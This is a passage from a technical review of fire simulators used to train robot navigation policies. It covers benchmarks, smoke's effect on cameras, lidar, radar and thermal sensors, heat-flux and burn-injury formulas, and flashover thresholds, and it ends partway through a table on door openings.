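FireGround, a benchmark from November 2026, shows how much researchers can study without computing any of this. Zu and colleagues write the fuel and fire intensity of each burning object as Q and I, and give each civilian a health score H that starts at 100. Every short interval Δt, the software updates them:

Q ← max(0, Q − βΔt)

I ← max(0, I + gΔt − ηNΔt)

H ← max(0, H − λμτ / d)

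β and g are the constant rates of fuel use and fire growth, and each of the N robots spraying the fire reduces its growth by η. The threshold for igniting nearby objects is an intensity of 0.40. A civilian's health falls only within a set radius of a burning object. In the last equation, τ is the total time the civilian has spent inside that radius, d is the distance to the nearest burning object, λ sets the overall rate of harm, and μ is 1 without a mask and 0.2 with one.

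The health equation has no term for heat, gas or smoke. A newly lit cushion does as much harm as a blazing bed at the same distance, and a second fire makes no difference unless it is nearer. A civilian in a smoke-filled corridor just outside the radius loses no health. As written, the equation has no term for walls either.

Because τ keeps growing, doubling the time near a fire roughly quadruples the harm but only doubles the thermal dose at a steady heat flux. An agent trained on this score would learn to rescue the person who has been exposed longest, even if somebody else is in much worse air. But in FireGround, unlike in Fire as a Service, a robot can keep a fire from spreading by spraying it early enough.

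Their results also point to a problem that better fire physics would not solve, which is that a model's ranking can depend on the form of its input. In one task, a single robot had to limit property damage using only what it could observe from its own position. Zu and colleagues gave their five AI models this information as written records from the simulator, as camera images, or as camera images with labels from object-recognition software. Claude Haiku 5.5 ranked first with records, saving 23.6% of the property value, but third with plain images (7.8%) and last with labelled images (7.1%). GPT-6 Luna ranked second with records (22.3%), fourth with plain images (5.5%) and first with labelled images (22.0%).

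Each figure averages 18 runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, such as the 1.3 points between the top two models with records. GPT-6 Luna's jump of more than 16 points is harder to attribute to chance. The ranking was steadier in a task with four robots and civilians to rescue, where switching from records to plain images only swapped the top two models. Three people who did the single-robot task from plain images saved 25.7% on average, more than any model did with any form of input, so the images contained enough information to work with.

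The fire equations were the same throughout, so even with a perfect combustion solver, the researchers could not have known which model to choose without the right kind of input. The comparison also does not show why a model does worse with images. The model may be bad at recognising objects, or smoke may be hiding them. The simulator selects what to include in the written records by casting rays from the robot's camera. These rays stop at walls and furniture but pass through smoke, so the records can include objects that smoke hides in the images.

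### Paying for accuracy

A solver's computing time depends mostly on the size of its cells. Halving the cell width puts eight times as many cells in the same room, and the time step usually has to halve too, so that gas doesn't cross more than one cell per step. The simulation therefore takes about 16 times as long. With cells a quarter of the original width, it takes about 256 times as long.

Cell size helps to explain why estimates of FDS's speed vary so much. Wagner and colleagues' figure of minutes to hours per simulated second is for fine cells. *OdorSpaces* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 20-centimetre cells to simulate gas leaks and small fires in 42 scanned indoor scenes. Its 11,442 ten-minute simulations come to about 45 hours of simulated time per scene, and the slowest scene took about two and a half days on 8 to 16 processor cores, which is within a few times of real time.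 With five-centimetre cells, the same simulations would take minutes per simulated second. The coarser cells capture less detail, since an 80-centimetre doorway is only four cells wide.

Running a simulator in real time is still slow for learning by trial and error. Lee and colleagues trained their policy over at least 30 million steps, most of which represent 2.5 seconds each, for a total of well over two years of simulated time. Fire as a Service, running in real time on one machine, would take about that long to generate the same amount of experience. Training a policy to copy 20 human runs needed far less simulator time. Lee and colleagues avoided the delay by running every FDS simulation beforehand and storing the gas concentrations four times per simulated second, so training only required looking up the stored values.

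Lee and colleagues' results are probably the best evidence that computed gas flow changes which methods work. Their agent had to find a hidden source using gas readings, a depth camera and its recent positions. They scored it by success, with a deduction for roundabout routes. In one set of scenes, a simple rule modelled on how moths follow a scent scored 36% on propane leaks, where the heavy gas stays near the floor. On methanol fires, all three simple rules they tested scored zero. Heat carried the carbon dioxide up and around the room, and the strongest reading was often in the wrong place. The learned policy scored 25% on the fires and 65% on the leaks. If a designer had just made the gas thin out with distance from the fire, following the strongest reading might well have worked in simulation.

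But stored fires can't respond to the agent. Storing versions with different doors open is practical for a few doors, but a house with six doors, each of which stays shut or opens at one of ten times, would need 11⁶ versions (about 1.8 million) for every starting fire. Lee and colleagues also left out ventilation and let no heat escape through the walls, so their buildings would not cool as real ones do.

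| | How the fire develops | Heat on the agent | Gas | Can the agent change the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire as a Service (Wagner and colleagues) | Computed from fuel, oxygen and temperature | Flux and dose, radiation only | Oxygen and carbon dioxide in the solver, no carbon monoxide, no gas sensors | No |
| SafeStep (Fang and colleagues) | Data from an unnamed NIST tool | Not in the toxic-gas FED | FED of toxic gases | No, the fire data come from a separate tool |
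| FireGround (Zu and colleagues) | Fixed growth rate for each object | None | None | Yes, by spraying it |
| OdorSpaces (Lee and colleagues) | Computed beforehand in FDS | Not reported to the agent | Carbon dioxide readings | No |

According to FSRI, the fire research institute, even FDS has a simpler chemistry option that produces carbon monoxide and soot in fixed proportions chosen by the modeller. This works well for fires with plenty of air. A second option produces more of both when air is short, as in a closed house, but still relies on a value fitted to experiments. An FED computed from FDS therefore depends partly on the modeller's choices, and it is least certain in the closed rooms where people are most likely to be trapped.

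Solvers also take a lot of human work. *FieryGS* (2026), which adds computed fire to scanned scenes, says the usual methods depend on hand-built geometry and expert tuning. Lee and colleagues had to repair their scans by hand and close off gaps in the walls and ceilings. Otherwise, the agent might have seen an open ceiling where the solver had a solid one.

This effort is hard to justify if a simple formula would do. A game engine could estimate the heat flux at a distance r from a small fire as P / 4πr², where P is the radiated power. A fire radiating 100 kilowatts would deliver about 8 kilowatts per square metre at one metre and 2 at two metres. Engines can already check whether a wall blocks the heat, and they can easily add the flux from several fires. Wagner and colleagues argue that their sensors also capture lopsided flames and fires that affect each other, but they didn't compare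 their routes with routes planned from such a formula.

A simple model may be enough in some settings. In *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026), a robot planned paths around a real propane fire from a training device, using a model in which radiation weakens with distance. The researchers assumed the fire's strength instead of measuring it and ignored heat carried by moving gas, but the robot could still keep a chosen safety margin around one steady flame.

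In a burning house, closed doors limit the fire's oxygen, and hot gas travels to rooms that the flames cannot radiate into. A solver should be most useful under these conditions, but Fire as a Service is weakest here because its robot cannot change the airflow. A useful next experiment would be to train one policy with the formula and another with a solver that updates the airflow when doors open or close, then compare the robots' thermal doses in the same finely simulated house.

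## Whether simulated sensors see what real sensors see in smoke

A policy can learn about heat and gas only through its sensors, so the simulated sensors have to fail where real ones do, however accurately the simulator computes the fire. If smoke never obscures the image from the simulated thermal camera, which detects long-wave infrared radiation, the policy will learn to rely on that camera and may go wrong in a real room where hot gas blanks out the image.

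### How smoke weakens light

Each metre of evenly spread smoke removes the same fraction of the light passing through it. The Beer-Lambert law expresses this as

I = I₀ exp(−kL)

where I₀ is the light's starting intensity, L is the distance through the smoke in metres, and k is the extinction coefficient, which rises with the amount of smoke. With k at 1 per metre, 37% of the light remains after one metre, 5% after three, and about one part in 22,000 after ten. Fire engineers often estimate the visibility of an object that only reflects light as 3/k, which here gives three metres. For a sign that lights itself they use 8/k, or eight metres. These are rules of thumb. Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka (2023), in *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel*, point out that visibility also depends on the lighting, so k determines it only indirectly.

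The same law limits what software can recover from a smoky image. The difference in brightness between a dark doorway and a white wall shrinks by the factor exp(−kL). An ordinary image has 256 grey levels, so even the largest possible difference falls below one level when kL passes about 5.5. With k at 1 per metre, a single image contains almost no trace of a doorway six metres away, and a program that restores the image cannot reliably locate it.

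Soot particles are mostly less than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, and they have less effect on radiation with a much longer wavelength. Soot's extinction coefficient, k, is roughly inversely proportional to wavelength. Smoke with a k of 1 for green light, at 0.55 micrometres, would therefore have a k of about 0.055 at 10 micrometres, a wavelength that thermal cameras detect. Over ten metres, 58% of the thermal radiation would get through. Smoke hardly affects radar, which uses wavelengths of several millimetres.

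Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, benefits much less. The scanner in Ladstaedter and colleagues' experiment works at 1.5 micrometres, where the same approximation gives a k of about 0.37. The pulse crosses the smoke twice, out and back, so the effective coefficient is about 0.73, not much better than the eye's 1. Many robot lidars use wavelengths of around 0.9 micrometres, for which the effective coefficient is about 1.2.

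A simulator needs a different amount of smoke for each kind of sensor. If it applies the visible smoke to all of them, the simulated radar will fail in smoke that a real one could see through. If it applies smoke only to the colour images, the simulated lidar will keep measuring walls that a real one could not reach.

### What AirSim's infrared image contains

Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón trained their 2020 policy on infrared frames from AirSim. A real thermal image depends largely on temperature, but AirSim's standard infrared image contains no temperature data. According to AirSim's *Image APIs* documentation, it is "just a map from object ID to grey scale", so an object with ID 42 appears in grey level 42.

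By default, AirSim uses an object's name to calculate the number that sets its grey level. It converts the name to lower case, drops digits and some punctuation, adds up the codes of the remaining characters, and takes the remainder after dividing by 255. An object named "fire" gets 167 and one named "door" gets 181, so the door looks slightly brighter than the fire. A fire named "flame" would get 7 and look almost black. Designers can also set the numbers by hand, and the documentation suggests adding noise for slightly more realism. Neither step makes the grey level depend on heat, so a sofa that catches fire stays the same shade unless a programmer changes its number.

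The 2020 paper mentions no replacement for this image, so the agent probably trained on object numbers. AirSim assigns these numbers to solid objects and terrain when it starts, but game engines usually draw smoke as particles. The smoke was therefore probably missing from the infrared frames, and the agent would have trained with a camera that even the thickest smoke could not affect.

Flames drawn as particles would also have been missing. The agent learned to avoid fire, so the researchers presumably gave burning objects their own numbers. Each fire could then have had the same unmistakable grey level in every frame. Such frames are close to the labelled images that helped the planner in the *HAZARD Challenge* experiment, and they would make recognition far easier than it is with a real thermal camera.

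A later version of AirSim still uses the shortcut. Cosys-Lab's *Image APIs*, the equivalent page for that version, describes the infrared image the same way.

### A thermal model for clear air

A more realistic model for the same simulator already existed in 2020. Bondi, Dey and colleagues described it in *AirSim-W* (2018) and built it to help drones find poachers and animals on the African savanna at night. It calculates each object's brightness from its temperature and its emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that a surface gives off at the same temperature. The team reports that adding the simulated images to the training data improved detection, so even a simple thermal model can be useful.

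But the savanna allowed the team to leave out most of what matters in a fire. Besides the object's own radiation, Bondi and colleagues list radiation that the air sends straight into the camera, radiation from the air that the object reflects, and radiation from nearby things that the object reflects. They keep only the object's own, on the assumption that the ground is mostly flat and the air is clear, dry and cool. In a burning room, the air is hot and smoky, and metal surfaces reflect the flames. A thermal model for that room would need at least

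S = τ[εB(T₁) + (1 − ε)B(T₂)] + (1 − τ)B(T₃)

where S is the radiation reaching the camera, ε is the object's emissivity, τ is the fraction of radiation that gets through the smoke, and B(T) is what a perfect emitter gives off at temperature T. The three temperatures are those of the object, its surroundings and the smoke. The AirSim-W assumptions amount to setting τ to 1 and dropping the reflected term.

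Hot smoke can hide a person from a thermal camera, even if the same smoke would be almost transparent when cool, because the smoke itself glows in the infrared. Suppose an object at 40 °C stands in front of a wall at 20 °C, behind three metres of smoke at 300 °C. With k at 0.055, 85% of the object's radiation gets through the smoke. But at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, the smoke's glow is nearly six times as strong as the difference between the radiation reaching the camera from the object and from the wall. Software could subtract a steady glow, but smoke moves, so its glow changes from frame to frame.

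### Measurements in real smoke

In 2014, engineers funded by the US Office of Naval Research tested eleven instruments in fire smoke: two infrared cameras, two visible-light cameras, two sonars, a radar, two lidars, a Kinect depth sensor and a night-vision device. They began with small-scale tests that separated the effects of smoke density and heat. One set used dense smoke below 100 °C, with visibility under one metre, and the other used thin smoke above 250 °C, with visibility over five metres. The radar and the infrared cameras did best.

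The engineers then measured the distance to objects in a smoke-filled room and hallway. The lidar made errors once visibility fell below four metres. A stereo pair of infrared cameras located objects to within 10% of the true distance, and radar to within 1%, however thick the smoke was. For a doorway five metres away, those margins are 50 centimetres and 5 centimetres, and 50 centimetres is a large error when the doorway is only 80 centimetres wide. The small-scale tests did not combine dense smoke with very hot smoke, which is the hardest case for an infrared camera.

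Ladstaedter and colleagues compared a colour camera, a lidar, a thermal camera and a radar in an Austrian test tunnel, where they burned a car tyre in petrol and diesel. Ten targets stood 15 to 66 metres from the sensors, and every second target had a small disc heated to about 40 °C for the thermal camera. In the first of two fires, the lidar lost the farthest target three minutes before the nearest. It reached about five metres further than the colour camera in that fire, but in the second its range collapsed slightly before the colour camera's. These results are roughly consistent with the wavelength estimate.

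The thermal camera did much better. At one moment of heavy smoke, only three of the colour camera's ten targets were visible, while even the faintest of the thermal camera's heated discs had nearly four times the contrast that the researchers required. But the setup favoured the thermal camera. A firefighter's camera would often be inside the smoke, whereas in this test fans blew the smoke away from the sensors for safety, and it had cooled considerably by the time it crossed the camera's narrow field of view.

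The radar detected all five targets within its range whenever it was running. But its operators had to start and stop it by hand and could not do so in the thickest smoke, so these detections come from the thinner smoke before and after.

### Cold smoke as a substitute

Tests with burning tyres require a fire crew and a tunnel, so roboticists mostly use artificial smoke. Ladstaedter and colleagues concluded from preliminary tests that "cold smoke cannot reproduce a real fire situation". Artificial smoke is a different material, and it has little heat to make it rise and spread like hot gas. In one of their scans, the lidar could still measure the lower part of a two-metre target while smoke was obscuring the upper part. Artificial smoke may not leave the clearer air near the floor where firefighters crawl.

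Three recent trials used lidar and radar to track a robot's own position in artificial smoke. In *AF-RLIO*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2025) drove a robot through smoke outdoors, using a system that switches from lidar to radar when the lidar data deteriorate. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded a route with lidar in clear air and had a robot repeat it with radar through smoke. In *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) combined the two sensors in a tunnel.

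| Trial | Smoke | Result in smoke | Reference for the true position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Smoke generators, outdoors | Position error of 12.8 m with lidar, 0.67 m with radar and 0.55 m with switching | Precise satellite positioning |
| Xiao and colleagues | Dense "chemical smoke" over 20 by 20 metres | Lidar badly degraded, radar unaffected, route completed | None reliable inside the smoke |
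| Mukherjee and colleagues | Theatrical fog machine with water-based fluid, in a tunnel | Lidar positions and maps degraded, radar kept working | Tape measure |

These results agree with the hot-smoke measurements on lidar and radar, so the evidence for those two sensors is fairly solid. A simulator in which lidar works normally in dense smoke is wrong. But none of the three trials included heat or used a thermal camera for navigation, so they provide no evidence about how hot gas blinds thermal cameras.

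Radar is resistant to smoke, but its data are sparser and less accurate than lidar's, and a simulator has to reproduce those weaknesses too. The radar that Xiao and colleagues used produced about 4,000 points per second, compared with 60,000 for their lidar. On one recorded drive through static surroundings, Qian and colleagues' radar-based method had a position error of 9.6 metres, against 1.8 for lidar. Radar signals also bounce off walls and floors and produce false points. In Mukherjee and colleagues' smoke-free run, a set-up with six radars had about four times the position error of one with a single radar. A policy trained on clean, dense simulated radar data would receive very different data from a real radar. The robot that repeated a route also had an advantage that is rare in a house fire, because somebody had already driven it along that route in clear air.

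In this field, data described as "real-world" may not come from real fires. *SmokeBench* (2025) describes itself as a real-world dataset of smoke in early-stage fires, but the researchers used real cameras to film smoke from a generator in sealed rooms, with no fire. They started recording before they released the smoke so that they could use the first clear frame as a reference for the smoky ones.

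Outside such controlled conditions, it is often hard to know what a sensor should have detected, and more realistic smoke makes it harder. *SmokeSeer* (2025), which presents a method for removing smoke from images, uses drone footage of real scenes, filmed with colour and thermal cameras in collaboration with a county fire department. It reports no numerical scores for that footage because the true scene behind the smoke was too hard to establish, and its measured accuracy comes from computer-generated smoke.

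### How thermal cameras fail

Thermal cameras, the main candidate for replacing ordinary cameras in smoke, have several weaknesses, one of which comes from the wide range of temperatures in a fire. If a camera spreads its 256 grey levels evenly from 0 to 600 °C, each level covers about 2.3 degrees, so a person ten degrees warmer than the wall differs from it by only about four levels. A narrower range makes the person stand out better, but everything hotter than the range saturates, meaning that it appears uniformly white. In the tunnel, Ladstaedter and colleagues converted their thermal images with a range of less than two degrees, which suited distant targets in cool air. In a room with a fire, the same setting would turn most of the picture white.

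Many thermal cameras adjust the range continuously, which creates a different problem. When a flame enters the view, the camera rescales the whole image, and a wall that was light grey may turn nearly black although its temperature has not changed. Software that tracks the camera's movement usually relies on each point keeping the same brightness from one frame to the next. *PL-LIT* (2026) describes how automatic rescaling breaks this assumption and makes the tracked features drift. It adds that thermal images tend to be noisy and low in contrast and texture even without rescaling.

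Movement degrades thermal images further. Carmichael and Skinner (2026) report in *TRGS-SLAM* that uncooled thermal cameras, the only practical kind for most robots, suffer from heavy motion blur, distortion from reading the image out line by line, and a fixed pattern of noise. On noisy recordings from a fast-moving real thermal camera, their method kept track of the camera's position, while every other method they tested failed. A camera on the helmet of a crawling firefighter would probably produce similar recordings.

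In the tunnel fires, a bare metal frame on one target also reflected so much heat that the researchers covered it with tape before the second fire. Flames and very hot smoke passing in front of the camera briefly blinded it. The target boards were almost invisible in the early thermal images because they were as cool as the tunnel, but they stood out clearly once the fire had warmed them. In AirSim's infrared image, the boards would keep the same grey level throughout.

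Even a perfect thermal image mostly shows the temperature of surfaces, but a firefighter choosing a route also needs to know how hot the air between them is. *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* criticizes most existing thermal mapping methods for representing objects and leaving out free space. A doorway with cool walls behind it can look safe while hot gas flows through its upper half.

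### The same view with and without smoke

The paired clean and degraded views from Ding and colleagues belong to FireVLN-Bench, a benchmark they released in October 2026. It avoids the missing-reference problem because its views are generated in Nvidia's robot simulator, Isaac Sim. The degraded views can include smoke, glare, sensor noise, poor lighting and motion blur, while the clean views still include the fire.

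The robot has to follow a written instruction through a building it did not see in training. Ding and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without simulated robot dynamics, such as slips, falls and imprecise movements. They call the version with dynamics the "physical environment", but they did not use a physical robot.

| | Clean images | Degraded images | Degraded images with FireNav |
|---|---|---|---|
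| Success without robot dynamics | 67.5% | 41.8% | 56.1% |
| Success with robot dynamics | 54.1% | 26.8% | 41.6% |
| Episodes with a collision (with dynamics) | 10.3% | 33.2% | 16.9% |
| Episodes with a false stop (with dynamics) | 3.2% | 13.5% | 5.0% |

Degraded images lowered the success rate by about 26 or 27 points in both versions and more than tripled the collision rate. Robot dynamics lowered the success rate by another 13 to 15 points. FireNav, the team's own method, recovered a little over half of the success lost to image degradation. Smoke alone may account for much less of that loss, since the other four kinds of degradation also contributed.

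The benchmark shows that navigation can improve even when the images don't look better, which is its most useful result for the argument about realism. Ding and colleagues tested eight existing restoration programs, using each to clean up the images before passing them to the same navigation model. One program, R2R-Compos, produced images that matched the clean versions slightly less well than the untouched degraded images did, yet it reduced the average error in the robot's planned positions from 0.67 to 0.62 metres. The program whose images matched best had a very slightly larger planning error than the program with the smallest error.

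In a control experiment, Ding and colleagues replaced FireNav's image-restoration network with one that had random weights, and trained only its connection to the navigation model. The success rate with robot dynamics was 37.8%, compared with 41.6% for the full method and 26.8% for the original model, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on learning to restore images. Training an adapter on the degraded images, without restoration, reached 35.3%. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on the task with degraded images.

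This is encouraging for people who train policies in game engines, where bad images for practice are easy to produce. But the smoke in the tests came from the same renderer as the smoke in training, so the adapter may have learned to handle poor visibility in general, or it may have learned the peculiarities of that renderer. A test on images recorded in real smoke could help show which, but the benchmark does not include one. Its navigation model also receives only colour images, so the results do not apply to thermal cameras, lidar or radar.

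### The kind of realism that matters

Photorealism probably has some value in thin smoke, where a colour camera still works and a policy has to recognise a door from a faint outline. Even there, two results weaken the case for it. Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector for real images on deliberately unrealistic textures, and in Ding and colleagues' tests, better-looking images did not reliably mean better navigation. Varying the smoke may matter more than making any one rendering realistic.

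Photorealism hardly matters in dense smoke. When kL is well above 5.5, a faithful simulator should give the colour camera an almost uniform grey image, which doesn't require a game engine. The policy then depends on thermal and radar data, which must be realistic in ways that a person looking at the screen would not notice. A thermal-camera policy would train better in a bare room of plain boxes than in a photorealistic furnished house with AirSim's object numbers, provided that the boxes had plausible temperatures and the camera had realistic noise, saturation and rescaling.

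A game engine can simulate much of this. A designer could give each object a temperature, as AirSim-W does, and raise it when the object burns. Randomly changing the grey scale would make the policy less likely to identify objects by their exact shade. The designer could also blank out random parts of the image to imitate glare, so that the policy learns to handle losing the picture for a few seconds.

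Random glare, like random surges in a fire's growth, is unconnected to its cause. In a real room, a thermal image washes out where the gas is hot, so a blank patch is a warning. To put the glare in the right place, the simulator needs the temperature of the gas along each line of sight. The solver that Wagner and colleagues use already computes gas temperatures, but they use it for heat readings and colour images. With a thermal camera model built on those temperatures, a policy could learn to turn away from the glare, whereas with random glare it would learn only to wait until the picture came back.

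## Whether simulated fire spreads and injures like real fire

If the simulated fire grows or spreads wrongly, the policy gets misleading images even with a perfect camera model. The score also has to reflect how fire harms people, and a score that counts only contact with flames, like the one in Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón's 2020 study, omits most of that harm.

### Heat without contact

The simple formula for the radiant heat flux from a small fire, which treats the fire as a single point, can also start from the heat release rate:

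q = χQ / 4πR²

Q is the heat release rate in kilowatts, χ is the fraction of it that leaves as radiation, and R is the distance from the centre of the fire in metres. A burning armchair can release about 1 megawatt. If χ is 0.35, the value that *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* takes from NIST research, the armchair radiates 350 kilowatts. The heat flux is then about 28 kilowatts per square metre at one metre, 7 at two metres and 3 at three metres.

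The flux falls to 2.5, the typical level for a working firefighter, only at 3.3 metres from the armchair. If the armchair stands in the middle of a room four metres by five, the corners are 3.2 metres away, so the flux exceeds that level everywhere in the room. An agent could still walk round the chair without touching a flame, and the 2020 scoring would count the route as safe.

The radiant heat flux depends on the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fire Dynamics Tools (FDTS)*, a 2003 draft handbook for fire inspectors at nuclear plants, gives values of the radiative fraction χ from about 0.15 for fuels that produce little soot, such as alcohol, to 0.60 for very sooty ones. For a 1-megawatt fire, that puts the flux at two metres between 3 and 12 kilowatts per square metre, though a game engine could draw the same flame for either fuel.

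The formula is also less reliable near the fire, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that it overestimates the heat. The commission cites an analysis of small pool fires in which the error was within 5% beyond about 2.5 fire diameters. If a 1-megawatt fire releases 250 kilowatts per square metre of floor, it covers a circle 2.3 metres across. A person one metre from the centre would be standing in the flames, and 2.5 diameters, or 5.6 metres, would be outside the room. The figure of 28 therefore makes sense only for a more compact fire.

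*Evaluation of Thermal Radiation Models for Fire Spread Between Objects* (Fleury, Spearpoint and Fleischmann, 2011) compared six such formulas with measurements taken half a metre to two metres from propane fires of 100 to 300 kilowatts. The point formula had the lowest average error, 29%, which rose to 31% where the flux was above 10 kilowatts per square metre. Its error was 18% for upright sensors and 76% for sensors facing the ceiling. Three formulas that treat the flame as a cylinder had average errors of 41%, 58% and 221%.

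This is good evidence for using a simple formula near a small, steady fire. But furniture radiates differently from propane, and Fleury and colleagues burned their gas under an extraction hood, which removed the hot smoke. With χ at 0.35, about 65% of the fire's power leaves by means other than radiation, mostly in hot gas. In a room, the layer of hot gas under the ceiling also radiates. Donnelly, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Thermal Environment for Electronic Equipment Used by First Responders*, cite measurements of up to 4.5 kilowatts per square metre several metres from the doorway of a burning room that had not reached flashover. That is enough to hurt bare skin, even though an agent there would be far from any flame.

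### What skin and equipment can take

The limits below come from NIST reference values, test levels and firefighter trials described by Donnelly and colleagues, and training slides by the fire researcher Madrzykowski (2026).

| Radiant heat flux (kW/m²) | Bare skin | Firefighter in full gear |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Below the level for rapid pain | Normal working level |
| 3 to 5 | Pain | Above the normal working level |
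| 10 | Second-degree burn in about 10 seconds | Tolerable for one minute, with damage to equipment |
| 20 | Second-degree burn in under 4 seconds | Level at the floor when flashover begins |
| 80 to 84 | Instant second-degree burn | Roughly the level in the 30-second clothing test |

The clothing test exposes fabric to the heat of a flashover for 30 seconds, but this does not mean the wearer can withstand that heat for as long. Donnelly and colleagues write that a firefighter in such conditions has only seconds to leave. In his slides, Madrzykowski also treats the limits of the gear and the limits of the person inside as separate questions.

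The mask may fail before the clothing. Garments have to survive five minutes at 260 °C without igniting or melting. Polycarbonate, the usual material for the lens of a breathing mask, softens at about 140 °C and melts at about 230 °C, according to Madrzykowski. If the lens fails, the firefighter starts to breathe smoke, and a simulator that scores only heat on the body would miss the FED of toxic gas.

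Thermal dose improves on counting flame contact, but it ignores how quickly the heat arrives. Ten seconds at 10 kilowatts per square metre delivers 100 kilojoules per square metre and causes a second-degree burn. A hundred seconds of strong sunshine delivers the same dose without causing such a burn, because the skin has time to carry the heat away.

Engineers who assess burn hazards therefore often use q^(4/3) × t, which gives more weight to intense heat. NIST's burn times fit this measure well, giving 215 for 10 seconds at 10 kilowatts per square metre, 202 for 5 seconds at 16, and 217 for 4 seconds at 20. The measure fails for weak heat, since it would predict a burn after less than four minutes in the sun.

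The choice of measure can change which route looks best. In Wagner and colleagues' test with three fires, the longest route had only 6% less thermal dose than the middle one, but it would score about 23% lower on the weighted measure if the heat were spread evenly along each route.

A designer could also use graded limits. *Toward improved thermal exposure classes for structural firefighters* sorts combinations of air temperature and radiant heat into six classes, from routine through two "ordinary" and three "emergency" levels. FSRI says these classes reflect what modern protective equipment can withstand. A reward could penalize the agent slightly for each second in an ordinary class and much more in an emergency class, which would encourage it to leave a hot room before it reached a flame.

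### A robot beside a propane fire

The February 2026 experiment with a propane fire in *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* also checked the robot's heat estimate against a measurement. A Spot robot combined a thermal camera with stereo cameras to give each visible point a position and a temperature. Its software grouped the points above 100 °C, took the largest group as the fire and fitted a hemisphere over it. It then estimated the fire's power as

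P = σAT⁴γ

where A is the area of the hemisphere, T is the flame's absolute temperature and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiation. The researchers assumed a flame temperature of 1,200 °C and set γ, a correction factor, to 0.4 because that gave reasonable results. They put the resulting power into the point formula with χ at 0.35.

The software estimated the fire at 78.5 kilowatts, which gives 10.79 kilowatts per square metre at 0.45 metres from its centre. To check this, the researchers put half a litre of water at the same distance, and it warmed by 20 degrees in 722 seconds. After allowing for the heat lost to the surrounding air, they calculated a flux of 6.4 kilowatts per square metre, so the prediction was 69% too high. They also weighed the gas tank before and after. The propane used could have supplied at most about 70 kilowatts, less than the software's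 estimate.

The error becomes proportionally smaller when the robot converts flux into distance, because flux falls with the square of distance. With a limit of 2.5 kilowatts per square metre, the predicted safe distance was 0.93 metres and the one based on the measurement was 0.71 metres, so a 69% overestimate of flux became an overestimate of about 31% in distance. The error was on the safe side. The extra 22 centimetres would rarely matter in an open yard, but they could rule out a usable route along a corridor.

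This test covers one steady fire, measured at one distance. The formula also seems wrong to multiply by the radiative fraction χ, because the Stefan-Boltzmann law already gives radiated power. Without χ, the prediction would have been about 31 kilowatts per square metre, almost five times the measured value. The reasonable result therefore depends on constants that suit this burner, and a burning sofa might need different ones. The thermal camera could not help set them because it measured temperatures only up to 192.5 °C.

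The robot walked straight over the burner when it was off and went around it when it was lit. When a wall stood between the robot and the fire, the robot took a shorter route sheltered by the wall. But the researchers report no heat measurements on the robot during these walks, and they have not tested the method on more than one fire at a time. Their model also ignores hot gas, which in a burning house can flow around a wall that blocks radiation, so the sheltered route might not be safe there.

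### Thirty per cent of a floor on fire

In the 2020 game-engine study, A* failed once fire covered 30% of the ground, while the learned agent coped with up to 76%. Readers can check these percentages against a room four metres by five and 2.4 metres high, with one open door 0.8 metres wide and 2 metres high.

Thomas's correlation, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes among its methods, estimates the heat release rate needed for flashover in kilowatts:

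Q = 7.8S + 378A√h

S is the area of the walls, floor and ceiling excluding the opening, A is the area of the opening and h is its height. Thomas derived the formula by balancing the heat a fire releases against the heat the room loses, and took its constants from experiments. Here S is 81.6 square metres, A is 1.6 square metres and h is 2 metres. The two terms are 636 and 855 kilowatts, so flashover needs about 1.5 megawatts.

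Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón give no heat release rate for their flames, so the comparison needs an assumption. At 250 kilowatts per square metre of burning floor, the 20-square-metre room would look like this:

| Share of floor on fire | Burning area | Heat release rate | Compared with the flashover threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 m² | 0.5 MW | One third |
| 30% | 6 m² | 1.5 MW | Equal |
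| 76% | 15.2 m² | 3.8 MW | Two and a half times |

By this estimate, A* fails at about the point where the room flashes over, and the learned agent's advantage at higher coverage is in rooms nobody could cross. Donnelly and colleagues report that the heat flux at the floor can reach 170 kilowatts per square metre after flashover, 17 times what a fully equipped firefighter can tolerate for a minute.

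The figure of 250 kilowatts per square metre is an assumption, and real furnishings vary widely. It is lower than the figure for any liquid in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fuel table, where methanol works out at about 340 and petrol at about 2,400. A slightly weaker fire at 30% coverage would stay below the threshold, so that conclusion is sensitive to the assumption. The conclusion about 76% coverage is much firmer, because the fire would reach the threshold at only 98 kilowatts per square metre.

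The threshold is uncertain too. A simpler formula by Babrauskas, 750A√h, gives 1.7 megawatts for the same door. A third method, which accounts for how fast heat escapes through the walls, gives slightly under 1 megawatt for a room lined with half-inch plasterboard. All three estimates are far below 3.8 megawatts. A fire that has burned only briefly needs more power than one that has already warmed the walls, but probably not as much as 3.8 megawatts.

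A better objection is that the coverage figures describe a whole scene in a building with several floors, so the fires could have been small and scattered through large halls. A defender could also say that coverage was only a difficulty setting for comparing algorithms. That is a fair use, but then the 76% is little evidence of how severe a real fire the agent could handle.

### What an open door does

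The same 48-cubic-metre room holds about 58 kilograms of air, and each kilogram can support about 3 megajoules of burning. If the room were sealed, a 1-megawatt fire would use up all the oxygen in less than three minutes, and it would weaken well before that. Engineers call a fire ventilation-controlled when the air supply limits it.

Once the door is open, hot gas leaves through the upper part and fresh air enters through the lower part. As a rule of thumb, the inflow in a very hot room is about 0.5A√h kilograms per second, enough to support 1,500A√h kilowatts of burning. Comparing that limit with Thomas's correlation shows what happens as somebody opens the door wider:

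| Width of the door opening | Most power the incoming air can support | Power needed for flashover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.4 MW | 0.8 MW |
| 20 cm | 0.8 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 40 cm | 1.7 MW | 1.1 MW |
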